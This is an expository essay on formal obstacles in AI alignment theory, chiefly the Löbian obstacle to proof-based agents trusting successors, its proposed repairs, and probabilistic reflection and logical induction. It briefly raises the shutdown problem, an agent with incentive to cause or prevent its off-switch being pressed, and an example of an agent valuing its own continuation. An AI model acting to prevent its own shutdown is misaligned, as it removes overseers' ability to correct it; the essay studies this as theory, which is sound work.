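# Formal obstacles in AI alignment theory: telling real difficulties from artifacts of the formalism

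## What a formal obstacle is and when it counts as an artifact

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that do what their designers intend, including systems more capable than the designers. Some alignment theorists describe an agent as a mathematical object, write down the properties a safe agent should have, and try to construct an agent with all of them. Often they either prove that no such agent exists or find that every construction they try fails. Either outcome is a formal obstacle. Theorists have run into such obstacles with some very basic requirements, such as that an AI be able to trust an improved version of itself, or that it let people switch it off.

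It is harder to say what a formal obstacle means for real machines. The agents in these proofs deduce everything from axioms or maximize a number across every possible future, and no machine that anyone is likely to build does quite that. So the obstacle may reflect a problem that any capable system will have to face, or it may be an artifact, produced by the mathematics used to state the problem. Researchers who confuse the two can spend years on a puzzle that exists only in their formalism, or dismiss as a technicality a problem that later causes a real system to fail.

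### Why theorists formalize

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, did much of the early work of this kind, and its researchers like to explain it through chess. In an 1836 essay, Edgar Allan Poe correctly argued that a human player must be hiding inside the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton. But he also argued that no machine could play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, whereas a chess position doesn't determine the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfect chess by searching the tree of all legal games. Nobody could run it, and a computer did not beat the world champion until 1997. Still, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) argues that search trees gave programmers the concepts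 they needed to explain why a practical shortcut should work. Soares and Fallenstein want similar concepts for AI systems that pursue goals reliably.

MIRI (2015) used this idea to choose problems, by asking what we would still be unable to solve even if the challenge were far simpler. Suppose you have a computer the size of Jupiter and want the universe to contain as much diamond as possible. Nobody knew how to write that program. The known brute-force methods treat each hypothesis about the world as a black box that outputs predictions. A program that maximizes diamond would have to find the carbon atoms within a hypothesis, and keep finding them after it replaced its atomic physics with quantum mechanics. The example stipulates plenty of computing power, so a lack of it cannot be the obstacle.

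The Alignment Forum article *unbounded analysis* shows how a vague goal becomes a list of requirements. The goal is an AI that can trust its successor, meaning an agent it builds or its own later self after modification. An agent could meet this goal as worded by simulating the successor exactly and checking everything it would do. But the agent would then have to be larger than its successor, which makes the solution useless for self-improvement, where the successor is supposed to be the larger one. The theorist therefore adds a requirement, or desideratum, that the agent approve the successor by general reasoning, without computing each of its actions in advance. In the next model, agents prove theorems about their successors and have unlimited time to search for proofs, but the theorists did not know how to proceed from there. The article concedes that the difficulty may be "an artifact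 of the logical setup", then challenges anyone who doubts that it is real to show how probabilistic reasoning removes it.

The goal of "an AI that lets us switch it off" can be made precise in the same way. Soares and Fallenstein describe the "shutdown problem" as finding preferences that lead an agent to shut down when someone presses a button, without giving it a reason to cause or prevent the press. This gives three conditions, and one can ask whether any set of preferences meets them all.

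### The common form

Most of the results have the same shape:

> No object in class *C* has all the properties *D*₁, …, *D*ₙ, given assumptions *A*.

*C* might be all agents that maximize expected utility, or all computer programs. The *D*s are the desiderata. *A* covers everything else the proof uses, such as what the agent knows and what its environment can be like. People outside AI are most likely to know this kind of result from Kenneth Arrow's theorem on voting, where *C* is the set of rules that turn individual rankings into a group ranking. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) lists the theorem's desiderata, which include the absence of a dictator and a transitive result. Each desideratum looks harmless, but no rule satisfies all of them.

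Physicists call such results no-go theorems. *No-go theorem*, an entry in nLab, a wiki on mathematics and physics, defines one as a theorem showing that an approach is impossible although it looks as if it should be possible, and adds that such theorems often expose loopholes. *No-Go Theorems* (Dardashti 2021), by a philosopher of physics, gives the most careful account of their structure. It describes a no-go result as a contradiction. A goal, perhaps together with some well-supported background beliefs, conflicts with physical assumptions, the mathematical structure that represents them, and the framework around both. Giving up any one of these removes the contradiction, but the proof doesn't establish which one to give up. Physicists have often given up the goal, understandably, because it was the only item not yet part of established physics.

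In the alignment version, a statement of the common form can fail to match the original goal in its class, desiderata, assumptions or language. An old result in geometry illustrates the first three. Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that no construction with compass and unmarked straightedge divides every angle into three equal parts. If we enlarge the class of tools to include a straightedge with two marks on it, a method of Archimedes works. The original tools are enough if we weaken the desideratum from an exact third to an error thinner than a pencil line. They are also enough if we drop the assumption that the construction ends after finitely many steps, because repeated halving can then produce 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … of the angle, which adds up to 1/3.

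A formal model of an agent can also differ from the real agents it is meant to describe. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a standard model of an ideal learner, stands outside its environment and exchanges only actions, observations and rewards with it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts this with any real machine, which is part of the world, smaller than the world, and able to alter itself. A theorem about one kind of agent need not hold for the other. Formal requirements can also be too strong, as when a theorist demands proof that a successor is safe but the goal requires only very good grounds for thinking so, or too weak, as the exact-simulation answer showed.

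Formal assumptions mislead most when nobody examines them. In 1932 John von Neumann published a proof that no theory of hidden variables could complete quantum mechanics. Three years later Grete Hermann objected that one of his formal assumptions already contained the conclusion. Hardly anyone noticed, and a 1963 paper still treated the proof as decisive. In 1966 John Bell argued that the proof did not support the informal conclusion, and in 2010 Jeffrey Bub argued that Bell had misread it. Dardashti uses this history to show that people read the same theorem differently.

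Language is the hardest of the four to notice because it rarely appears among the premises. In the 1960s physicists hoped to combine the symmetries of space and time with the "internal" symmetries that relate different kinds of particle. Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved in 1967 that, under five listed conditions, the two combine only trivially, with neither acting on the other. Work on the project largely stopped. Their list omitted a condition that everyone took for granted, that symmetries form a Lie algebra, the usual mathematical structure for them. Between 1971 and 1974 three groups with separate motivations used a more general structure and got the combination that the theorem seemed to rule out, now called supersymmetry. None of their original papers cited the theorem. Dardashti concludes that mathematical structure deserves more suspicion than it gets. Experiments can show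 that a structure is too poor to describe the facts, but they don't rule out the many richer structures.

### Three verdicts

A formal obstacle is an *artifact* if it disappears in another formalism that still expresses the original goal. The goal must stay the same because abandoning it would remove any obstacle. An obstacle is a *relocated difficulty* if it disappears in the new formalism but an equally serious problem replaces it. It is a *real difficulty* if it comes from the goal itself and so appears in every formalism that can express that goal. Nobody can check every formalism, so the judgment that a difficulty is real is always a matter of degree, and it becomes stronger as serious attempts to reformulate the problem fail.

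The word "artifact" has a history in the philosophy of logic. *Vagueness and mathematical precision* (Cook, 2002) defends the use of exact mathematics for vague language by treating a formalization as a model. Some parts of a model represent the phenomenon, while others, the artifacts, only make the model easier to handle. For example, if a theory assigns "he is tall" a truth value of 0.62, the second decimal need not correspond to anything about tallness. Roughly, a formal obstacle is an artifact when its proof depends on parts of the formalism that don't represent anything in the phenomenon.

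Supersymmetry makes the Coleman–Mandula theorem a good example of an artifact, at least for physicists who wanted to combine spacetime and internal symmetries and did not care which algebra they used. Earlier work on the same problem gives an example of a relocated difficulty. In 1964, William McGlinn showed that the combination was trivial if the larger structure was built in a certain restricted way. A year later, Lochlainn O'Raifeartaigh lifted the restriction and found non-trivial combinations, but each had a physical flaw. One type needed a space of translations with more than four dimensions. Another could not guarantee an operation that quantum mechanics needs for measurable quantities to be real numbers. Removing the original obstacle therefore left physics no better off. Verdicts of this kind can change with later work, since supersymmetry provided an escape within a decade.

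Whether a theorem counts as an artifact can also depend on the goal. Wantzel's theorem is an artifact of the permitted tools for a carpenter who wants to cut a board at a third of a given angle, but it is the answer for someone asking what Euclid's tools can do. The self-trust problem is a sharper example. In 2016, the funder Open Philanthropy sent several MIRI papers to anonymous reviewers, one of whom proposed an easy way around the problem: add enough axioms vouching for the reasoning of successors to cover any finite number of generations. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, granted that this helps in a sense. But he explained that MIRI had no plan to run agents made of arithmetic and was not merely "unwilling to pick a big number". It wanted to know how a reasoner can rely on its own reasoning at all. The extra axioms remove the obstacle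 for a thousand generations of theorem-provers, but they do little to answer Soares's question.

Soares also gave the most common argument for taking idealized obstacles seriously. He agreed that real systems will use heuristics, but argued that if the heuristics approximate something that would not work, they probably will not work well either. This seems right, but it leaves open whether a given heuristic approximates the ideal in the theorem or some other ideal that nobody has written down yet. Much of the disagreement over particular obstacles is about this question.

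Readers of impossibility results tend to draw conclusions that are too pessimistic or too optimistic. *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (2025) goes from a theorem about one class of systems to the claim that interpretability research is "self-defeating" and that no computational approach to safety can escape the result. That conclusion rests almost entirely on a further premise, that every such approach depends on the class in exactly the theorem's sense. *The Deterministic Horizon* takes the optimistic view that each impossibility result, properly interpreted, is a design specification, much as Arrow's theorem shows which voting axioms a designer may choose to relax. To its credit, it names what would count against this view, namely results whose only practical lesson is to avoid the problem altogether. Dardashti, who is more careful than either, reads no-go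 theorems "at first" as directions for further search, and allows that the impossibility reading grows stronger if the search keeps failing.

### Theorems and failed attempts

An impossibility proof rules out every construction in a class, while a series of failed attempts shows only that those attempts failed. Soares and Fallenstein's account of logical priors, the probabilities a reasoner should give to mathematical sentences before it has proved or refuted any of them, includes both. Marcus Hutter and colleagues had defined a prior with attractive properties, and Will Sawin and Abram Demski then proved that no program can approximate it. Demski and Paul Christiano had each proposed other priors. None seemed fully satisfactory, but that left open whether a better one existed. Soares and Fallenstein added that it was not yet clear which properties such a prior should have.

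Repeated failure to overcome an obstacle is evidence that the difficulty is real, and the evidence is stronger when different attempts fail for the same reason. But failing to see how something could be done doesn't prove that it is impossible. Poe could not see how gears might choose a chess move, and he thought mathematics could prove that a mind was controlling a chess-playing machine of his day.

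### Two formalisms

Most of the cases use one of two mathematical languages. The older is the formal theory, which consists of a precise vocabulary, a list of axioms, and rules for deriving new sentences from old ones. A *proof* is a finite list of sentences in which each is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, so a computer can check it line by line. Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers, has axioms for zero, "the next number", addition and multiplication, plus the principle of induction (if zero has a property, and the number after any number with that property also has it, then all numbers have it). It interests alignment theorists because programs can be encoded as numbers, so a sentence of arithmetic can express a claim such as "this program outputs 7". A *proof-based agent* takes an action only after proving, in a fixed theory of this sort, that the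 action achieves the agent's goal.

A theory is *consistent* if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. It is *sound* if everything it proves is true. Soundness is the stronger property, since a consistent theory can still prove falsehoods. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent theory cannot prove its own consistency if it contains enough arithmetic and a program can list its axioms. Löb's theorem, a related result, is the source of the trouble with successors.

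The other language is expected utility. A *lottery* is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A *utility function* *u* gives each outcome a number, and the expected utility of a lottery is the average of these numbers weighted by probability:

> EU = *p*₁*u*(*x*₁) + … + *p*ₙ*u*(*x*ₙ)

A family rates a picnic in the sun at 10, a picnic in the rain at 0 and the cinema at 6. With a 70% chance of sun, the picnic is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, so they choose the picnic. At 60%, the two plans tie at 6 and the family is *indifferent*. Any small improvement to one plan, such as free popcorn at the cinema, would then decide between them.

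An agent's preferences are *complete* if, for any two lotteries, it either prefers one or is indifferent, meaning that any improvement to one would make it the preferred option. People's preferences often seem incomplete. Someone torn between a career in law and one in music will probably stay torn if the law firm adds £500 to its offer. No utility function can represent this *preferential gap*, because it would have to give the two options equal numbers, and raising one would break the tie. Von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent whose preferences are complete and meet a few other conditions chooses as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function. Theorists who model an agent as an expected utility maximizer therefore assume completeness, whether or not they list it as an assumption.

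### The cases

The evidence comes from six groups of obstacles. The Löbian obstacle concerns a proof-based agent that must decide whether to build a successor that reasons as it does. Utility indifference is an attempt to make an agent neutral about its off switch by adding a compensating term to its utility. The shutdown theorems concern what preferences an agent can have if it is to be useful and leave the switch alone. In the grain of truth problem, agents must predict opponents as capable as themselves, so each has to model a reasoner that is modelling it. The fifth group consists of impossibility results that cover every program or every policy, for instance by ruling out a general test of whether a program is safe. The last group concerns inferring what people want from behaviour that is not fully rational.

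## The Löbian obstacle: why a proof-based agent cannot trust an agent like itself

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, and Marcello Herreshoff posted a draft paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. They wanted to describe an agent that would approve building an agent very like itself, which would approve building another, and so on, like tiles repeating across a floor. The most straightforward design could not approve even its first copy. They named the obstacle after the logician Martin Löb, whose theorem causes it.

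*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (Yudkowsky, 2013), the post announcing the draft, explains why the draft's agents act only on proofs. If an AI rewrote itself a billion times, with an independent one-in-a-million risk of corrupting its goals each time, about a thousand rewrites would go wrong. Yudkowsky thought that tests on sample problems were the wrong tool for changes that could be catastrophic. Proofs don't accumulate risk this way, because if the axioms are true, so is every theorem, however many there are. He did not think that a realistic AI would work like the agents in the draft, and only suggested that something like proof might suit certain kinds of self-modification.

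### The missing step

Imagine a program that operates a dam. Its goal *G* is that the town downstream never floods. Its theory *T* contains Peano arithmetic and a description of the dam, the river and the program's own code. It follows one rule:

> Take action *b* only if *T* proves "if I take *b*, then *G*".

The program now considers handing the dam over to a faster successor that uses the same theory and the same rule. Handing over is itself an action, so *T* must prove that it leads to *G*. The natural argument goes like this:

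1. The successor's code lets it take an action *b* only if *T* proves that *b* achieves *G*.
2. So for every action *b* that the successor takes, *T* proves that *b* achieves *G*.
3. So every action that the successor takes achieves *G*.
4. So handing over the dam achieves *G*.

(The program also needs to know that no harm follows if the successor finds no proof and does nothing. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff make this a separate condition.)

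The program can conclude from the successor's code that "*T* proves that *b* achieves *G*", but it still has to get from there to "*b* achieves *G*". If it were approving one known action, such as opening the east sluice tonight, it could find the proof itself. But it is approving decisions that the successor will make next spring, in weather that nobody can foresee. So it needs the general statement that whenever *T* proves an action achieves *G*, the action does achieve *G*. This is the soundness of *T*, at least for sentences of this form, and the program must prove it inside *T*.

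*T* can't prove this, although a person who accepts *T* would grant it without much thought, since accepting a theory more or less means believing that what it proves is true.

### Löb's theorem

Write □*P* for "*T* proves *P*". This is itself a sentence of arithmetic, about the numbers that encode proofs. The soundness of *T* consists of all the sentences □*P* → *P* ("if *T* proves *P*, then *P*"), one for each *P*. Löb's theorem concerns any one of them:

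> If *T* proves □*P* → *P*, then *T* proves *P*.

According to Löb's theorem, a theory can prove □*P* → *P* only if it can also prove *P*, though one might expect a decent theory to prove the implication for every *P*, including unsettled conjectures. The implication is therefore unavailable for sentences the theory cannot prove, which is where it would be useful.

The proof needs three facts about □. If *T* proves a sentence, then *T* also proves that the sentence is provable in *T*, because a computer can check a proof and arithmetic can describe the check. *T* also proves the general form of this fact, □*P* → □□*P* for every sentence *P*. And *T* proves that if *P* → *Q* and *P* are both provable, then so is *Q*.

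The proof also needs a strange sentence, *L*, which amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then *P*". Gödel's methods make it possible to write such a sentence in arithmetic, so that *T* proves *L* ↔ (□*L* → *P*). Now suppose that *T* proves □*P* → *P*, and reason inside *T*:

1. Suppose □*L*, that is, *L* is provable.
2. *L* implies □*L* → *P*, so □*L* → *P* is provable too.
3. Since *L* is provable, □*L* is also provable.
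4. Putting these together, *P* is provable, which is □*P*.
5. By the assumption □*P* → *P*, it follows that *P*.

So *T* proves □*L* → *P*. *L* is equivalent to this sentence, so *T* also proves *L*, and therefore □*L*. From □*L* and □*L* → *P*, *T* proves *P*.

Let *P* be 0 = 1. If *T* proved its own soundness, it would prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1". By Löb's theorem it would then prove 0 = 1, and from that it would prove every statement, so the dam program could prove that opening all the sluices in a storm keeps the town dry. Gödel's result about consistency is this special case, because "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" is equivalent to "0 = 1 is not provable".

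### Where the obstacle appears

The same obstacle can arise when an agent is not replacing itself. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, describes a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems for it. The assistant uses the machine's own theory, and the machine knows this. When the assistant reports a proof of a sentence that would permit the machine to act, the machine can infer that the sentence is provable, but not that it is true. It therefore has to get the proof and check every line, even though it already knows the check will succeed.

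The machine can have the same trouble with its own reasoning. Weaver imagines a sentence whose proof is astronomically long, but a short proof shows that this long proof exists. The machine knows it could prove the sentence with enough time, but can't act on that knowledge.

Paul Christiano gave a more striking example, in which someone offers an agent $10 to destroy itself. A sensible agent would refuse if it expected to do much better by carrying on. Suppose the agent's job is to make money and, left alone, it would make $1,000, mostly through later decisions based on information it doesn't have yet. It can prove that it will act only when it has a proof of profit, but it can't conclude that the profits will be real, because the obstacle applies to its later self as it does to any other successor. It can easily prove that it would get the $10. The example leaves open how the agent weighs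 a proven gain against an unproven one, and so whether it accepts. But the agent has no formal reason to value its own future decisions, and therefore none to stay in existence, except where it can work out in advance what it would do.

The restriction Löb's theorem imposes makes some sense, even though it looks perverse. In an endless line of referees with no first member, each could accept a theorem because the previous referee accepted it. They could all use the same standards, and know this about one another, without anyone ever having checked the theorem. Any workable form of trust has to rule this out, so something must guarantee that the chain ends at a referee who has checked the theorem. This part of the obstacle does not seem to depend on arithmetic.

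### Trust that runs out

The easiest way to guarantee a stopping point is to have each agent trust only weaker theories. A theory *trusts* another if it proves that whatever the other proves is true. Let *T*₀ be the theory we began with, and let *T*₁ be *T*₀ plus axioms stating that *T*₀ is sound. Adding axioms for the soundness of *T*₁ gives *T*₂, and repeating this gives *T*₃. None of these theories trusts itself, so the construction doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem.

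A dam program that uses *T*₃ can approve a successor that uses *T*₂, because the missing step in the argument is an axiom of *T*₃. That successor can approve one that uses *T*₁, which can approve one that uses *T*₀. But *T*₀ has no such axiom for itself or for any stronger theory, so the fourth program can run the dam but cannot approve a fifth like itself.

Starting at *T*₁₀₀₀ gives a thousand approvals, which is roughly what Open Philanthropy's anonymous reviewer suggested. Starting with infinitely many soundness axioms still allows only finitely many approvals. Let *T*_ω combine all the theories *T*₀, *T*₁, *T*₂ and so on. An agent that uses *T*_ω trusts every theory in the list, but it must choose one of them for its successor. If it chooses *T*₁₀₀₀₀₀₀, a million approvals remain. Logicians can continue the list far beyond *T*_ω, but every descending sequence of theories still ends after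 finitely many steps.

The chain also makes each generation worse at mathematics. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones after every cut. The player always wins eventually, whatever the order of the cuts. Peano arithmetic can prove this for any given height of hydra, but not for all heights at once. Adding axioms for the soundness of Peano arithmetic makes the general proof possible. An agent that is supposed to be improving itself therefore gives up real deductive power when it moves its successor down the chain.

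### Two unending chains

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted an endless chain of theories that never fall below some fixed strength. Reversing the tower, so that *T*₀ trusts *T*₁, *T*₁ trusts *T*₂, and so on forever, does not work. No theory in the reversed tower explicitly trusts itself, but they are all defined in the same way, so raising every index by one in a proof of 0 = 1 in *T*₀ gives a proof of 0 = 1 in *T*₁. *T*₀ can prove that this works for any such proof. Since it trusts *T*₁, it can then prove its own consistency, and so it is inconsistent.

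The draft's first construction blocks this by attaching a condition to the trust. Each theory *T*ₙ has axioms of the form:

> If *n* does not encode a proof of 0 = 1 in set theory, then whatever *T*ₙ₊₁ proves is true.

For any particular *n*, checking the condition takes only a finite computation, so every theory in the tower can trust the next. Raising all the indices at once would require proving the condition for every *n*. That would amount to proving that set theory is consistent, which these theories cannot do. This avoids the contradiction, and every theory in the tower is at least as strong as the original *T*.

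The agent now trusts its successor, but it has lost the soundness that was the reason for using proofs. *T*₀ can prove that if the condition held for every *n*, then *T*₀ would be contradictory. From this, *T*₀ proves that the condition fails for some *n*, which means that set theory is inconsistent. Almost every mathematician thinks this is false. An agent that acts on its theorems can act on this one. It would accept a plan to start the dam's emergency pumps as soon as a computer search finds a contradiction in set theory, because it can prove that the search will succeed, but if set theory is consistent, the pumps never start.

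*Parametric polymorphism*, the other construction, uses a single theory for every generation. It adds to *T* a symbol κ, which stands for some whole number, and no axiom settles which. Then, for every statement φ(κ), it adds the axiom:

> If κ > 0 and this theory proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1) is true.

So the axiom guarantees that the theory's own theorems are true, but with κ reduced by one. This helps if we change the dam program's goal to "no flood in the next κ days". If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, the program installs the successor today and checks directly that today is safe. From tomorrow, the successor will act only on proofs that its actions prevent floods for κ days. The program can't assume that the conclusions of these proofs are true, but the axiom lets it conclude that there will be no flood for κ − 1 days from tomorrow. Together with today, that makes κ days,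 as the goal requires. The successor can approve its own successor in the same way.

A short argument shows that the axiom is safe, despite its close resemblance to a statement of soundness, provided that *T* is true of the ordinary whole numbers. If κ is 0, the axiom holds trivially because it never applies. If all the axioms are true when κ is 4, then all the theorems are also true when κ is 4, which makes the axiom true when κ is 5. By induction, the axioms are true whichever whole number κ is. The theory can't prove that κ is greater than 0, since it would then prove its own consistency.

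If the theory proves that the town is safe for κ days, someone looking at it from outside can conclude that the town is safe for good, because the result holds whatever number κ is. The agent can't make this inference, and it is hard to say what κ is supposed to mean to it. The method also suits goals that divide into days, such as keeping a town dry, but finding a cure for a disease doesn't obviously divide that way. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff concede in the draft's abstract, which Yudkowsky reproduces in the announcement, that their technical methods only partially address the underlying puzzles. I would go a little further. Both methods remove the obstacle from the proof, but the tower replaces it with a false theorem and parametric polymorphism replaces it with a number that has no clear meaning, so both seem to relocate the problem more than solve it.

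In *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015), Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar applied the approach in HOL4, a program for checking proofs in higher-order logic, by implementing a principle of the form "if φ is provable, then φ". Higher-order logic is considerably more expressive than Peano arithmetic. The principle is compatible with Löb's theorem because it depends on an additional assumption, that there is a set large enough to contain a model of the whole logic. The logic with this assumption therefore trusts the logic without it, much as *T*₁ trusts *T*₀.

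Fallenstein and Kumar extended the principle to *model polymorphism* by assuming an infinite hierarchy of such sets. Roughly, an agent proves its claims for models of many sizes, and the hierarchy of models takes the place of κ. This shows that a proof checker can handle this kind of reasoning. But it requires a strong assumption, that enormous infinite sets exist, to say when one finite program may replace another.

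### Changing what counts as permission

The repairs so far have changed the theory. One could instead relax the rule for acting, but this can go badly wrong. Suppose we call an action *acceptable* if it achieves *G* or if *T* proves that it is acceptable. By definition, *T* proves "if *T* proves that *b* is acceptable, then *b* is acceptable". By Löb's theorem, *T* then proves that every action *b* is acceptable, so the rule permits the dam program to do anything.

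A more careful rule would let the agent act on a proof of the permitting sentence *A*, a proof that *A* is provable, a proof that this is provable, and so on. This handles the assistant's theorem and the astronomically long proof, but Weaver shows that it still leaves gaps. The agent might prove "either *A* is true or *A* is provable" without being able to prove either half. Either half alone ought to permit the action, but the rule doesn't cover the combination.

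A similar gap arises with general statements. Suppose the agent may act if every whole number *n* has some property, and it has proved "for every *n*, *T* proves that *n* has the property". It may still be unable to prove that every *n* has the property. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had asked whether a better theory could always make this last inference, and Weaver proves that no consistent theory of the relevant kind can. For example, let the property be that *n* does not encode a proof of 0 = 1 in *T*. If *n* has the property, *T* can prove this by a mechanical check. If *n* lacks it, then *T* is inconsistent and proves everything, including that *n* has the property. So *T* can prove that every instance is provable. If it could then conclude that every *n* has the property, it would have proved its own consistency.

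Weaver's own solution adds a notion of *assertibility* to the theory. A sentence is assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for it. His axioms let us infer "*A* is assertible" from *A*, but not the reverse. They also omit the law of excluded middle, the principle that every sentence is either true or not, for sentences about assertibility. These omissions prevent paradoxes. For example, the system can contain the sentence "this sentence is not assertible" without contradiction, but it would become inconsistent if we could also infer *A* from "*A* is assertible".

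If we add an axiom stating that the main axioms are assertible, the theory can prove that all of its theorems are assertible, because the rules of inference preserve assertibility. This doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem, because the theory has not proved that its theorems are true. Weaver then changes the rule for acting so that if *A* permits an action, so does "*A* is assertible". The assistant's report is now enough to act on, since whatever is provable is assertible. The rule also covers "either *A* is true or *A* is provable", because *A* is assertible in both cases, and the axioms let the agent infer that a general statement is assertible if each of its instances is.

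It is safe to act on arithmetical sentences that are only assertible if the underlying arithmetic is sound. Weaver proves that, under this condition, his system never proves a false arithmetical sentence and never proves that such a sentence is assertible. Consistency alone is not enough, because if we start with Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, the system proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. As with κ, only people who study the system from outside and already accept that its arithmetic is sound can have the full reassurance.

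These results concern assistants that prove theorems and leave the acting to someone else. Weaver suggests preserving this arrangement where possible, by forbidding the second agent to act or by restricting which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite. A successor that acts for itself is much harder to approve, because the first agent must vouch in advance for every judgment the successor will make.

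For that case Weaver offers a chain in which all the agents use the same theory but have different conditions for acting. The first agent need only prove that its action makes *G* assertible κ₁ times over, meaning that it is assertible that it is assertible, and so on, that *G*. The second agent's condition is the same with κ₂ in place of κ₁, where κ₁ = κ₂ + 1. Reasoning about the second agent's proofs adds one layer of assertibility, which the first agent's condition allows. The numbers go down by one with each agent, without end. Ordinary whole numbers can't do this, but assuming the equations κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1, and so on leads to no contradiction, because any single proof uses only finitely many of them. A chain of a hundred agents could start at 100.

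Weaver calls this system "admittedly nonstandard" and assumes without proof that versions of his earlier theorems hold in it. He finds Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's constructions clever but also nonstandard in flavour, and thinks this is probably unavoidable unless somebody fundamentally changes the problem. Replacing proof with probability is such a change. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski (2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents who reason probabilistically.

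## What happened to the Löbian obstacle when proof was replaced by probability

If Armstrong was right, the Löbian obstacle comes from proof and not from trust. Everyday experience supports him, since people more or less trust their own reasoning without having proved it sound. But switching to probabilities is not enough to avoid the problem. Löb's theorem depends on a sentence that refers to its own provability, and it is just as easy to write a sentence that refers to its own probability. So before a probabilistic agent can trust itself, someone has to show that it can have beliefs about its own beliefs without contradiction.

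### Beliefs about one's own probabilities

In the 1930s Alfred Tarski proved that no consistent theory containing arithmetic can define truth for its own sentences. With such a definition, one could write "this sentence is not true", which would be true exactly when it was not true. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced a "loophole" in this theorem, which Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász had found by replacing truth with probability.

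Write P(φ) for the probability that a reasoner gives to a sentence φ. The reasoner's language also contains a symbol for P, so that its sentences can mention its own probabilities. Quotation marks, as in P('φ'), show that a sentence is mentioning one. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, gives the main principle:

> If *a* < P(φ) < *b*, then P(*a* < P('φ') < *b*) = 1.

Suppose a reasoner gives the twin prime conjecture a probability of 0.7. By this principle, the reasoner is certain that the probability it assigns is between 0.69 and 0.71, and also between 0.6999 and 0.7001. The intervals are open, meaning they exclude their endpoints, so however narrow they become, the reasoner never has to be certain that this probability is exactly 0.7.

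This small amount of doubt avoids the liar paradox. Yudkowsky's example is the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%". A reasoner that knew its own probabilities exactly couldn't consistently give this sentence any probability. If it gave less than 30%, it would know that the sentence was true and give it 100%. If it gave 30% or more, it would know that the sentence was false and give it 0%. A reasoner that follows the principle can give the sentence exactly 30%. It is certain that its probability is between 29.99% and 30.01%, but under the principle it can't tell whether the number is slightly under 30%. It can therefore think there is a 30% chance that it is slightly under, which matches the probability it gave the sentence.

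The four authors show that suitable probabilities exist for every sentence at once by taking any assignment of probabilities and considering all the assignments that would be right about it, in the sense of the principle. A fixed-point theorem then guarantees that at least one assignment is right about itself. The drawback is that the reasoner can know its own probabilities to any precision but never exactly. In the discussion below Yudkowsky's post, one of the authors calls this a modest limitation and compares it to programming, where nobody relies on two decimals being exactly equal.

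Christiano brought the idea to a workshop, where the group spent a week proving that version after version could not work. A working version came the day after the workshop was due to end. Yudkowsky remarks that if they had not been trying to solve the problem, they would have had just another batch of impossibility results. Each proof was presumably correct about the version it addressed, and someone who read only the proofs would have had good reason to give up.

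The proof shows that the probabilities exist but gives no way to compute them, and Yudkowsky stressed that nobody had yet worked through how a self-modifying agent would use them. The principle also concerns a reasoner's knowledge of its own beliefs, but the dam program had to determine whether its successor would be right.

Choosing actions brings a further problem. A reader of *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* constructed a case in which an agent can take a safe $5 or gamble on $10. The gamble pays unless a self-referential sentence is true, and the agent gives that sentence a probability of 0.1. The gamble is therefore worth $9 on average, but the agent can satisfy every requirement in the paper and still take the $5. The agent is certain that it will not gamble, so the requirements barely limit what it believes would happen if it did. It can believe that the sentence would then probably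 be true, which makes the $5 look better.

### A market that trusts its later prices

Three years later, *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) described a method that a computer can run in principle. It treats a reasoner's probabilities as market prices. Every mathematical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 0.5 is a price of 50 cents. Meanwhile, a slow process proves theorems one after another. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits by trading at its prices while risking only a limited amount.

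Suppose a program quickly produces an endless list of theorems, each of which takes years to prove. If their shares kept selling for well under $1, a trader could buy one, wait for the proof, collect the dollar and repeat forever. The condition rules out such a trader, so the prices must approach $1 long before the proofs arrive. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter paper by the same team, compares this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after checking enough of them.

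A logical inductor can have some confidence in the theory it works with. It can't prove that the theory is consistent, but if the theory is consistent, the inductor learns to give a probability near zero to a contradiction turning up within any time limit that a program can compute. This is enough reassurance for most purposes.

A logical inductor can also form accurate beliefs about its own current probabilities. It assigns probabilities that approach 30% to a series of sentences like Yudkowsky's, one for each day, all with a threshold of 30%.

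It is harder for a reasoner to trust its future beliefs. Expecting its probabilities not to rise or fall on average is not enough. Suppose a reasoner gives a claim a probability of 0.5 and expects its later self to work out the answer and then believe the opposite. It expects to move to 0 if the claim is true and to 1 if the claim is false, so its expected future probability is still 0.5, even though it thinks its later self will be wrong either way.

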